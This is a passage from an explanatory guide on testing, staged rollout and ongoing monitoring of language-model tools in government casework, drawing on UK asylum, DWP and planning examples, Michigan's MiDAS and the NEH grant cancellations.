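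A senior specialist could judge the quality of the replies by reading a random sample against the original letters, without knowing which cases had a summary. The specialist could reuse the facts listed for scoring the summaries. For example, if the summary of the permit letter left out the mother, the specialist can check whether the reply dealt with the risk to her or only apologised for the delay.

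The office should still survey staff, because they notice things the measurements miss, such as summaries that always make the date hard to find. It should ask about particular summaries soon after staff have used them, and report the number of replies as well as the percentages.

Complaints, review requests and appeals may arrive months after a decision. Before the pilot starts, the office should arrange to keep a list of its case numbers, noting which cases had a summary, and set a date to look up what happened to them. A year later would be reasonable for most complaints. The list has to include cases without summaries so that the office can compare appeals between the two groups.

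## Deciding whether to extend the model to higher-stakes work

After a pilot goes well, somebody will suggest using the model for other work. Suppose the complaints office in our example also handles applications for hardship payments, small emergency grants for people who have run out of money. The same model could sort these into "probably eligible" and "probably not". The software is already running and the staff know how to use it.

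The pilot result applies only to the same task, similar submissions, the same version of the model and the same checking. A model that can tell a parking complaint from a bin complaint may be bad at judging whether somebody can afford food. A pilot that ran in the autumn didn't include the letters that arrive after the annual tax bills go out in April. A new version of the model may need new instructions, as the Department for Transport found with CAT.

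Of the pilot's conditions, an office is most likely to drop specialist checking, because it takes the most staff time. If specialists checked every proposal during the pilot but check only one in twenty afterwards, most of the errors they used to correct will go through. The model would be the same, but the office would never have tested it with so little checking.

### What changes when the stakes rise

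In the earlier example, the model put 400 of 4,000 letters in the wrong category and specialists caught 60% of those errors, leaving 160. For most complaints, an uncaught error means a delay. At the same rates, 160 of 4,000 hardship applications would end up in the wrong group, and some of those applicants would go without money they were entitled to.

Suppose the office would accept no more than ten such errors. Specialists would then have to catch 390 of the 400 wrong proposals, or 97.5%. By the rule of three, they would have to catch about 120 planted errors without missing one before the office could be confident they were that reliable. The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures caught only 31% of the errors that depended on a definition. Specialists should do better, but the office may find it easier to have them judge each application without seeing a proposal.

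People also have more reason to influence a model that marks them as eligible for a payment than one that sorts complaints by topic. If a charity or a web forum works out which phrases lead to a payment, many applicants will use them, including some who don't qualify. The model's accuracy on past applications would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones, because the earlier applicants weren't writing for a model. Civil servants already worry about this happening in consultations, according to *Whitehall and AI*, Aiyar-Majeed and Gill's account of two private discussions at the Institute for Government, a UK think tank.

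Higher-stakes work also puts staff under more pressure to agree with the model. It often has a backlog that ministers have promised to clear, and an official who overrules the model may have to defend the decision if it turns out badly. The campaign group Privacy International complained to the UK's information regulator in August 2025 that "design nudges" in two Home Office tools lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. One is the IPIC tool for immigration cases. The other recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Officials used it in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. The complaint's claims are allegations, but an office can test for the problem by planting errors and seeing whether staff catch them.

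An office also has more legal duties when it decides about money or status. Someone whose complaint is sent to the wrong team has little to challenge in court, but someone refused a payment can ask what information the official relied on and whether it was accurate. If the official relied on an AI-generated summary, the office has to be able to produce it. In the EU, a tool that sorts people by eligibility for essential benefits would probably also count as high-risk.

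### A decision at every stage

The safest way to extend a model is in stages, with a decision at the end of each. The person who decides shouldn't be on the project team, because its members have spent months on the tool and want it to succeed.

| Stage | Evidence needed to go on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | The model agrees with a senior specialist about as often as another specialist does, and no important category does badly | The head of the casework team |
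| Silent run | The results hold on live mail, including scans and attachments | The head of the casework team, using figures from an analyst outside the project |
| Contained pilot | Specialists catch enough planted errors, no case moves without confirmation, and the office saves time after checking | The senior official answerable for the service |
| Same task, more units | The results hold in each new unit with the level of checking it will keep | The same official, with legal and equality advice |
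| Higher-stakes task | New evidence from past cases, a silent run and a contained pilot | A panel that includes someone from outside the organisation and someone who represents the people affected |

At each stage, the office decides whether to extend, repeat, redesign or stop. It should extend only if the result clearly meets the threshold it set beforehand. Suppose it required the model to flag at least 90% of urgent letters, and in an eight-week silent run the model flagged 76 of 80. That is 95%, but with so few letters the true figure could be anywhere from about 88% to 98%.

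Repeating the test makes sense here. If the office ran it for another eight weeks and got the same result, the model would have flagged 152 out of 160 urgent letters across both runs, and the lower end of the range would rise to just over 90%. The office should decide before the first run that it may repeat the test only once. Otherwise it could keep repeating the test until it gets the result it wants, or never decide.

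Redesign makes sense when the office knows why the model fails and can fix the cause. If the model recognises only 30 of 100 letters about discrimination because two definitions overlap, specialists can rewrite the definitions. The office then has to restart testing, beginning with past cases, because the earlier scores apply only to the old instructions.

The office should stop if checking takes longer than the work it replaces, or if the specialists miss errors that could seriously hurt someone and no change to the process fixes this. It should also stop if the results of the repeated test are still unclear. A manager will find it easier to stop if the office has already agreed that a stopped pilot counts as a useful result.

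### DWP's sample test

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) faced this kind of decision in 2025, during its consultation on disability benefits and employment support. The Incubator for AI ran the large test of Consult, in which 125 reviewers checked the tool's themes, to help DWP decide whether to use Consult on the full set of responses when the consultation closed.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decided to use the tool. Makinson and colleagues refer to the decision in their evaluation, and an annex to DWP's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* includes a section on the department's use of the tool.

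The test supports this decision better than it supports the claim that Consult is as accurate as people. DWP mainly wanted to know which arguments came up most often. When reviewers corrected Consult's answers, the 140 most common themes moved by an average of half a place in the rankings for each question, and only four moved more than two places. Because the reviewers started from Consult's answers, these figures probably understate the errors somewhat, but the broad order looks reliable.

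Consult drew up its themes before the consultation closed, and people who replied later might have raised different points. The Incubator for AI therefore had reviewers check another 200 responses to each question after the closing date, and agreement with Consult was slightly higher than before. Any office that pilots a model on the first few weeks of a longer exercise should do the same.

The results for campaign responses are more doubtful. Only about 14,800 people answered DWP's own questions directly, while 33,200 used surveys by three other organisations, according to *Green Paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics*, an article on the claimant advice site Benefits and Work. The Incubator for AI tested responses from a campaign website separately. Agreement with Consult nearly doubled between the first round and the second, in which only one reviewer checked each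 answer. Makinson and colleagues call the two rounds together "sufficiently encouraging". Under the procedure above, an unexplained jump like this would be a reason to repeat the test with two reviewers.

DWP also relied on the developer's own evidence, since the Incubator for AI both built and evaluated Consult. Such evidence is tolerable when the tool ranks arguments that officials can read for themselves, but it would be a poor basis for using the tool to sort the same people's benefit claims.

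### The asylum tools after their pilots

The Home Office published the results of its own asylum tool pilots in April 2025. It recommended fixing the limitations the evaluation had found before any full rollout, monitoring accuracy, quality and use continuously in the early stages, and carrying out a full evaluation after deployment. The pilots had been too small to show whether the tools affected some groups of applicants differently or were worth the money.

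The policy search tool went to all decision-makers in July 2025. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* gives January 2026 as the planned date for the summary tool's full rollout, but on 24 March 2026 the minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament that the tool was still "awaiting operationalisation".

On 20 April, Norris said that two AI tools were in use in asylum casework, but added in the same answer that the summary tool had not yet been rolled out. According to an answer published on 28 April, that tool became operational on 27 April. Most likely, it did go live that day and the earlier answer was loosely worded.

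The answer of 28 April is more worrying because it describes no check on a summary before somebody uses it. An MP had asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. Arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out" on the day the tool went live.

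In the pilot, specialists read every summary and removed 9% before any reached a decision-maker. After the rollout, they checked only a sample. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% of the 203 summaries they assessed between April and July 2026 failed. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed.

Illingworth's underlying numbers don't quite add up. He reports 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unexplained. A summary goes to the second review if it fails the first or somebody flags it, so the most reliable figure is probably the 30 failures at the second review, or 15% of the sample. If the specialists chose the sample at random, the true failure rate is between about 11% and 20%.

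The live failure rate is probably worse than the pilot's, although the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. The pilot's checkers removed summaries with missing information, but under the current marking form an omission alone doesn't fail a summary. The live rate could therefore be even higher by the pilot's standard.

Open Rights Group, a campaign group that spent six months investigating the tools, objects that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage is uncertain because it divides 203 by an estimate of 70,000 cases, and nobody outside the department knows how many summaries the tool wrote. A random sample of 203 is large enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, whatever the total. But checking so few summaries protects very few applicants, since any faulty summary outside the sample still goes to a decision-maker.

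The policy search tool now gets even less attention. In April, Norris said that experts were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing was over. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the Home Office's country notes are already summaries, so the tool produces summaries of summaries. An official who relied on one could miss a recent change in a country either because the note was out of date or because the tool left out the note's caveats.

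### The legal opinion and the ministers' replies

In March 2026, the campaign group Open Rights Group published a legal opinion in which three barristers concluded that parts of the Home Office's use of the tools were likely to be unlawful. The opinion carries less weight than a court ruling, and the campaign group paid for it, but its arguments would apply to many other offices.

English law requires a public body to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it acts. This is called the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports the barristers' argument that the Home Office could breach this duty if it doesn't properly assess the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of discrimination and whether a method without AI would save as much time. The pilots were small,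 and the Home Office hasn't published how many decisions it reviewed for quality, so it isn't clear that they would satisfy the duty.

The barristers' most practical argument is that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants about the tools and show them the summaries. An applicant is the person most likely to notice that a summary has the wrong month or leaves out a threat, and could correct it at almost no cost to the department. Turley confirmed in August that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell applicants that it has used AI in considering their claims.

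Ministers have mostly replied that people make the decisions and must read all the evidence. This addresses the fear that a model is deciding claims, but not the objection from Alsherif and Deen that a summary shapes what an official notices before the decision. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, made the same point in a May 2025 Context article, *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*. The rule that officials must read everything is a good one, but the department would need to show that they follow it when they also have a summary.

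The department has also confirmed that it didn't apply the government's AI Playbook, which gives guidance on using AI safely, and referred to the pilots when explaining why. The Playbook came out in February 2025, after the pilots had ended but before either rollout, so the timing excuses not applying it to the pilots but not to anything later. The Home Office has declined to commission an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". For applicants, though, a tool available to every caseworker is well past early deployment.

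On 12 October 2026, Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent evaluation. It also noted that the monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Many things affect those figures, so they don't show that the tools slowed anyone down, but they make it harder to claim that the minutes saved in the pilots have sped up the system.

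Both tools were still in use at the end of October. The Home Office said it regularly evaluates them and plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian report. The department is working on another tool to help caseworkers write asylum letters.

The pilot justified a longer trial in which specialists still read every summary, but not giving decision-makers unchecked summaries. Under the staged procedure, a confirmed failure rate of around 15% would mean going back to full checks, or withdrawing the summaries until the promised results are out.

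### Michigan's fraud findings and the humanities grants

Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when software goes from sorting cases to deciding them. From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which people who no longer used their online accounts might not see. If no satisfactory reply came in time, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any official reading the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

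When the agency later reviewed its findings, it had to reverse about 85% of roughly 40,000 that MiDAS had made alone, and about 44% of another 22,600 in which staff had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But a 44% error rate with people involved is a strong argument against treating human involvement as a safeguard in itself. MiDAS used rules, not a language model, and a discrepancy between two records was a good reason to look at a case, but the agency treated it as proof.

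In spring 2025, the US National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and archives, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. According to court filings in a lawsuit by scholarly associations, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting unit, put short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related at all to diversity, equity and inclusion. They limited the answer to 120 characters.

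This triage task looks about as simple as assigning the complaints office's categories, but "relates at all" is a very loose definition, and a short description leaves out most of what a grant pays for. An official could use such labels to decide which files to read first, but using them to choose which grants to cancel has higher stakes and would need its own test against the judgments of people who had read the full applications.

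### Whether governments extend pilots too slowly or too soon

One complaint about AI in government is that departments keep running pilots that don't lead to wider use. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said in March 2025 that government had few examples of successful use at scale and no systematic way to gather lessons from its pilots. Aiyar-Majeed and Gill note that, a year earlier, the National Audit Office had found that fewer than a quarter of the government bodies it surveyed had an AI strategy.

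This complaint has weakened since then. Consult has supported dozens of consultations, and every probation officer in England and Wales now has Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes meetings with offenders, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*. In its trials, the tool reportedly saved 25,000 hours over more than 150,000 meetings, or about ten minutes each. Some pilots also shouldn't be extended, because the tool didn't work. A pilot is wasted when it ends without anyone making a decision, or when it fails and nobody writes up the failure for the next department.

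The asylum case offers better evidence for the other complaint, that departments extend tools too soon. They do so partly because of deadlines. In July 2026 the Home Office announced a pilot of AI summaries of digital evidence for the police "with a view to scaling across all police forces in 2027" (*AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*). The pilot may well succeed, but once a department has announced a date, an unclear result is more likely to lead to a rollout than to a second test.

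PlanAssist is a more careful example, though it also has a target date. Google DeepMind's tool drafts reports on loft conversions and other home alterations, and council planning officers can edit the drafts before they decide. It is expanding from three English councils to 15, in three groups over 12 months, according to *Un 58 % menos de tiempo y más del 70 %*, an article in the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO. If the trials go well, the government wants to offer it across England by the end of 2027, though councils won't have to use it.

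The task stays the same and the new councils include both cities and rural areas, so the trial should show whether the results hold elsewhere. The main published evidence of quality is weak, however. Google DeepMind says that officers approved more than 70% of the reports without changes, but this could mean either that the reports were good or that busy officers didn't check them carefully. Since 31 October 2026, officers have been able to decide simple applications without waiting for a planning committee, so their own check of the report matters more than it did in the first three councils.

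Aiyar-Majeed and Gill found no agreed measure of success for government pilots, and no clarity about who should decide which ones to extend. Without a threshold and a named person to apply it, a promising tool can stay in a pilot for years because nobody has the authority to approve it, while a minister who needs to clear a backlog can extend a doubtful one. They suggest that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology could take on the role. The department would be well placed to set common standards and collect results, but it also includes the Incubator for AI, which builds tools such as Consult. For higher-stakes work, an inspector or auditor with no tools of its own would be a better judge.

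## Monitoring after the pilot

If a model stays in use after its pilot, the pilot's figures start to go out of date. Suppose the model usually puts 8% of the complaints office's 500 weekly letters in the wrong category. The government then introduces a new charge, and another 50 people a week write in about it. None of the ten categories mentions the charge, and the model misplaces half of these letters. The overall error rate rises to about 12%, even though the model has not changed.

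A change of policy can make the model's proposals wrong even if the letters stay the same. If the office moves complaints about carers' permits from the parking team to the social care team, the model will keep proposing the parking team's category until somebody edits its instructions. The existing reference labels for those letters also become wrong on the day of the move.

People's behaviour changes too. Specialists may check less carefully after months of mostly correct proposals. If the staff of an advice website notice that letters containing "risk of harm" get quicker replies and add the phrase to a template, the model will flag more routine letters as urgent, and people in real danger will wait longer for a reply.

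Official guidance now expects testing to continue after launch. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the UK government's shared testing framework, says teams should test again whenever the data, the model release or the surrounding software changes, and should update the tests after incidents. CDDO's *Reference Operating Model* (2026) makes continuous assurance one of its four layers. But *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), a concept paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes UK practice as strongest at assessing whether a system is fit to go live.

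There is no standard method for monitoring AI systems after deployment, so an office has to calculate for itself how many checks it needs. In 2025 the US standards institute NIST held three workshops on monitoring, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants agreed on the need for monitoring, but that good methods are still "nascent". How often to monitor and how much of the work needs a person remain open questions.

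### When the supplier retires the model

Even if the letters, categories and staff stay the same, the supplier will eventually withdraw the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's schedule listed a shutdown date of 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1, 21 months after its release. GPT-5 will be available for 16 months. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud, normally retires a model 18 months after launch, but its June 2026 list gives GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only about 12 months. An office that spends six months on past cases, a silent run and a pilot could use up a third to a half of the model's lifetime before routine use begins.

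The retirement date also depends on where the office gets the model. GPT-4.1 retires on 14 October 2026 in the June list, three months before OpenAI's date, while Microsoft's US government cloud keeps it until October 2027.

Vendors sometimes give little notice before retiring a model. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4.1 three months ahead, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Three months is enough for one eight-week silent run of the replacement, but not for a second if the first gives unclear results. Microsoft sets the retirement date at launch, which helps with planning, but it names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before that date. In its government clouds, the old and new versions typically overlap for 30 days.

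A supplier can replace the model behind a triage tool without the office doing anything. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved standard deployments of two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered on that type of deployment. Customers can choose to upgrade when a new default appears, to upgrade only when the old model is retired, or never to upgrade, in which case the tool stops working on the retirement date. The last option is usually safest for casework, provided staff can still sort letters by hand, because they will notice if the tool stops, whereas a new model can make different mistakes for weeks before anyone notices.

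The FCDO's triage tool runs on another Microsoft product, the Power Platform. Microsoft replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 on that platform in July 2025, and it periodically upgrades the default model. An office should probably plan for a full re-test about once a year, with a shorter test before every smaller change.

### A fixed test set

After upgrading CAT's models and rewriting its instructions, the Department for Transport could automatically re-test the tool on the responses people had already labelled for its blind evaluation. Software engineers call this regression testing and use it to check whether a change has broken something that used to work.

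The complaints office could build a similar test from 400 closed letters with agreed categories. It should include about 100 urgent letters, some poor scans, some letters with hidden instructions and every serious mistake from the pilot. Before any change to the model, the instructions or the category list, the office would run the old and new versions on all 400 letters and compare the results letter by letter.

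Comparing only the scores could hide new errors. Suppose the old version gets 368 letters right and the new one 372. The new version may have corrected 20 old errors and made 16 new ones. A specialist should read those 16 before the change goes live. If several are urgent letters that only the old version flagged, the office should reject the new version despite its higher score.

Some of the differences will be due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same letter. The office can estimate how many by running the old version twice and comparing the answers. CAT's developers limited this variation by keeping the random choices and settings the same across several test runs. But newer models may offer less control. On the Power Platform, Microsoft lets users lower a setting called temperature to make answers more predictable, but not for GPT-5's reasoning model.

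A fixed test set also goes out of date. The 400 letters won't mention the new charge, and some of their labels will be wrong after a policy change. The office could add 50 recent letters each quarter and correct any labels that no longer apply. It should also keep a quarter of the set away from whoever writes the model's instructions. Otherwise that person will gradually adjust the instructions to suit the test letters, and the score will rise without the model getting better at new ones.

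The office should store the test letters and instructions in its own systems, with permission to keep them longer than the ordinary log. OpenAI will shut down both its testing tool and its service for storing reusable instructions on 30 November 2026. An office that kept its only copies there would have to move them by then, about six weeks before it had to replace GPT-4.1.

### The monitoring plan

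The test set can show what a planned change does to old letters. To find out what is happening to new ones, the office has to keep sampling live work. For 500 letters a week, a plan might look like this:

| Check | Frequency | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Blind check of 100 random letters | Weekly | How often the model is wrong |
| Blind check of 40 letters the model didn't flag, mostly containing words like "bailiff" | Weekly | Urgent letters the model misses |
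| 10 planted errors | Weekly | How often specialists catch a wrong proposal |
| Letters that one team had to pass to another | Monthly | Errors that got past the specialists |
| Complaints, repeat letters and appeals | Quarterly | Harm that the other checks missed |
| Error rates by group | Twice a year | Whether some people's letters go wrong more often |

A specialist who does a blind check still sorts the letter, so each blind check replaces a visible one. At the speeds Beskorovainyi reports, each blind check would take about 12 minutes longer, so 140 a week would add about 29 hours, which is most of a full-time job. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) supports assurance in proportion to risk, so an office that sorts only by subject, with no urgency flag, could reasonably do fewer blind checks.

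The 40 extra checks are necessary because the random sample will contain only about two urgent letters a week. If specialists chose these 40 at random too, and found nothing urgent for 12 weeks, up to about three urgent letters a week could still be missed. Choosing mostly letters that contain the search words makes specialists more likely to find these missed letters. The office should investigate every missed urgent letter individually, because more people may come to harm if it waits for a pattern.

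The ten errors planted each week are too few to interpret on their own. After 12 weeks there are 120, enough to measure a catch rate of 60% to within about 9 percentage points.

Differences between groups take longest to measure, and the Home Office left part of that work to ongoing monitoring after its asylum summary pilot. In the complaints office, where 10% of letters come from people learning English, the weekly sample would include about ten of these letters. At that rate, the office would need two years to collect the 1,055 required to distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 5%. It could collect them in about five months by blind-checking all 50 that arrive each week, if it can identify them fairly.

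### Why fewer corrections may be bad news

The log already records how often specialists change a proposal, and a manager may be pleased to see that number fall. In the pilot example, the model was wrong 10% of the time and specialists caught 60% of its errors, so they corrected 6% of proposals. Suppose that six months later they correct only 3%. There are at least two possible explanations:

| | Model is wrong | Specialists catch | Proposals corrected | Errors left in 4,000 letters |
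|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the pilot | 10% | 60% | 6% | 160 |
| Six months later, if the model has improved | 5% | 60% | 3% | 80 |
| Six months later, if checking has weakened | 10% | 30% | 3% | 280 |

The log would show the same 3% whether the model had improved or checking had weakened, but more than three times as many people would have their letters misplaced if checking had weakened. Blind checks would show whether the model had improved, and planted errors would show whether the specialists were still catching its mistakes.

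A steady correction rate can be just as misleading. If the model's error rate doubled to 20% while the share of errors that specialists catch halved to 30%, they would still correct 6% of proposals but miss 560 errors.

### How large a decline one week can reveal

Suppose the office has improved its category definitions since the pilot, and the model's usual error rate is now 8%. The number of errors in a sample of 100 will vary by chance even if nothing has changed. The standard error measures how much the sample's error rate typically varies:

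standard error = √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 100) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

Factories have long used a rule that raises an alarm when a result is more than three standard errors from normal. Here the limit would be 8% + 3 × 2.7%, or about 16%, so specialists would have to find at least 17 errors in a week's sample to trigger the alarm. If the error rate stayed at 8%, a false alarm would occur about once in eight years.

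An alarm is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but a week without one is weak evidence that all is well. If the error rate doubled to 16%, the weekly sample would raise the alarm only 43% of the time. Pooling several weeks makes the standard error smaller and allows a lower limit:

| True error rate | One week: 100 checks, limit 16.1% | Four weeks: 400 checks, limit 12.1% | Twelve weeks: 1,200 checks, limit 10.3% |
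|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 9% | 46% | 96% |
| 16% | 43% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% | 81% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The percentages in the table are the chances of an alarm. The new charge raised the error rate to 12%. Monitoring would probably miss that increase in any one week but would almost certainly detect it after 12 weeks.

Pooling helps a little less than the table suggests, because an office that checks each week separately has several chances to notice a problem. Over 12 weeks at an error rate of 12%, at least one weekly check would trigger an alarm about 67% of the time. Pooling is still clearly better, at 96%.

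Pooling can also delay the discovery of a sudden fault. If the error rate were 8% for three weeks and then jumped to 20%, the four-week average would be about 11%, which is below the four-week limit. The office should apply both the weekly limit, to catch sudden faults, and the pooled limits, to catch gradual decline.

These limits depend on the 8% rate being right. If it came from 400 blind checks in the pilot, the true rate could easily be 10%, and the weekly check would then give a false alarm about once a year. The office could reset the limits after the first 12 weeks, but should then keep them fixed. If it recalculated the usual rate every month, the limits would rise as performance slowly declined, and the decline might never trigger an alarm.

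A change of specialist can also affect the results of the blind checks. A new specialist who understands "Staff conduct" differently will disagree with the model more often, and the chart will look as if the model has got worse.

### Pausing the model and reopening cases

An analyst outside the project team should send the results to the head of the casework team every week and to the senior official responsible for the service every month. Specialists should also see them, since they are most likely to know why letters on one subject have started to go wrong.

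The pilot's stopping rules still apply. The office should also pause the model if the supplier changes it without a re-test, or if the catch rate for planted errors falls below a minimum the office set in advance. When the errors found in blind checks pass a limit, a second specialist should read the affected letters the same day without seeing the earlier answers. If the errors are real, the named person pauses the model.

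During a pause, the software hides the proposals and staff sort every letter themselves. For the 400 letters a week outside the random sample, this would take about 82 extra hours a week, or more than two full-time jobs. An office that hasn't arranged for those hours in advance will be reluctant to pause. A partial pause may be enough if all the new errors come from letters about the new charge. A keyword rule can send those letters to a specialist without a proposal while the model continues with the rest.

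Next, the office has to find the people affected. Suppose the supplier replaced the model four weeks before the alarm and the error rate doubled to 16%. The new version sorted about 2,000 letters and put 320 in the wrong category. If specialists caught 60% of those, 128 are still in the wrong category, and the office can't identify them from the log.

Checking all 2,000 letters again would take about 340 hours. It would be quicker to fix the instructions, run the model again and have specialists read only the letters where the new proposal differs from the recorded category. They should start with cases that are still open and letters that contain the urgent search words. Checking a random sample of the remaining letters would then show roughly how many errors this method had missed.

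If no single change explains the decline, the office has to go back to the last period with normal results, which could be impossible if the log has been deleted. The FCDO's tool keeps its data for only 60 days, while a 12-week pooled check covers 84 days. The case management system may still hold the original letters, but not necessarily a record of what the model proposed or which version was used.

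When the office finds a misplaced letter, it should write to the sender without waiting for a complaint, and give the case the place in the queue it would have had on the day it arrived. If the mistake made someone miss a deadline that the office controls, the office should treat the case as on time. The office may have no power to extend a legal deadline, so it should quickly tell the sender that the delay was the office's fault and how to ask for more time. It should also add the misplaced letter to the fixed test set.

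### What to publish

Few public bodies publish monitoring results. Some figures from the Home Office's spot checks of asylum summaries have become public, but in October 2026 the department was still promising its own updated results.

The FCDO lists two accuracy figures, 0.73 and 0.34, for what appears to be its old email classifier. These might be another example, if the classifier got worse in live use. Readers could tell whether it did if each figure had a date and a description of the sample.

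The complaints office could publish a page each quarter with its error rates, the number of letters each rate is based on and its range of uncertainty. The page should also give the dates of any changes to the model or instructions, the share of planted errors that checkers caught, any pauses and the number of cases the office reopened. It should leave out the words the office uses to search for urgent letters, since some people would add them to letters that aren't urgent.
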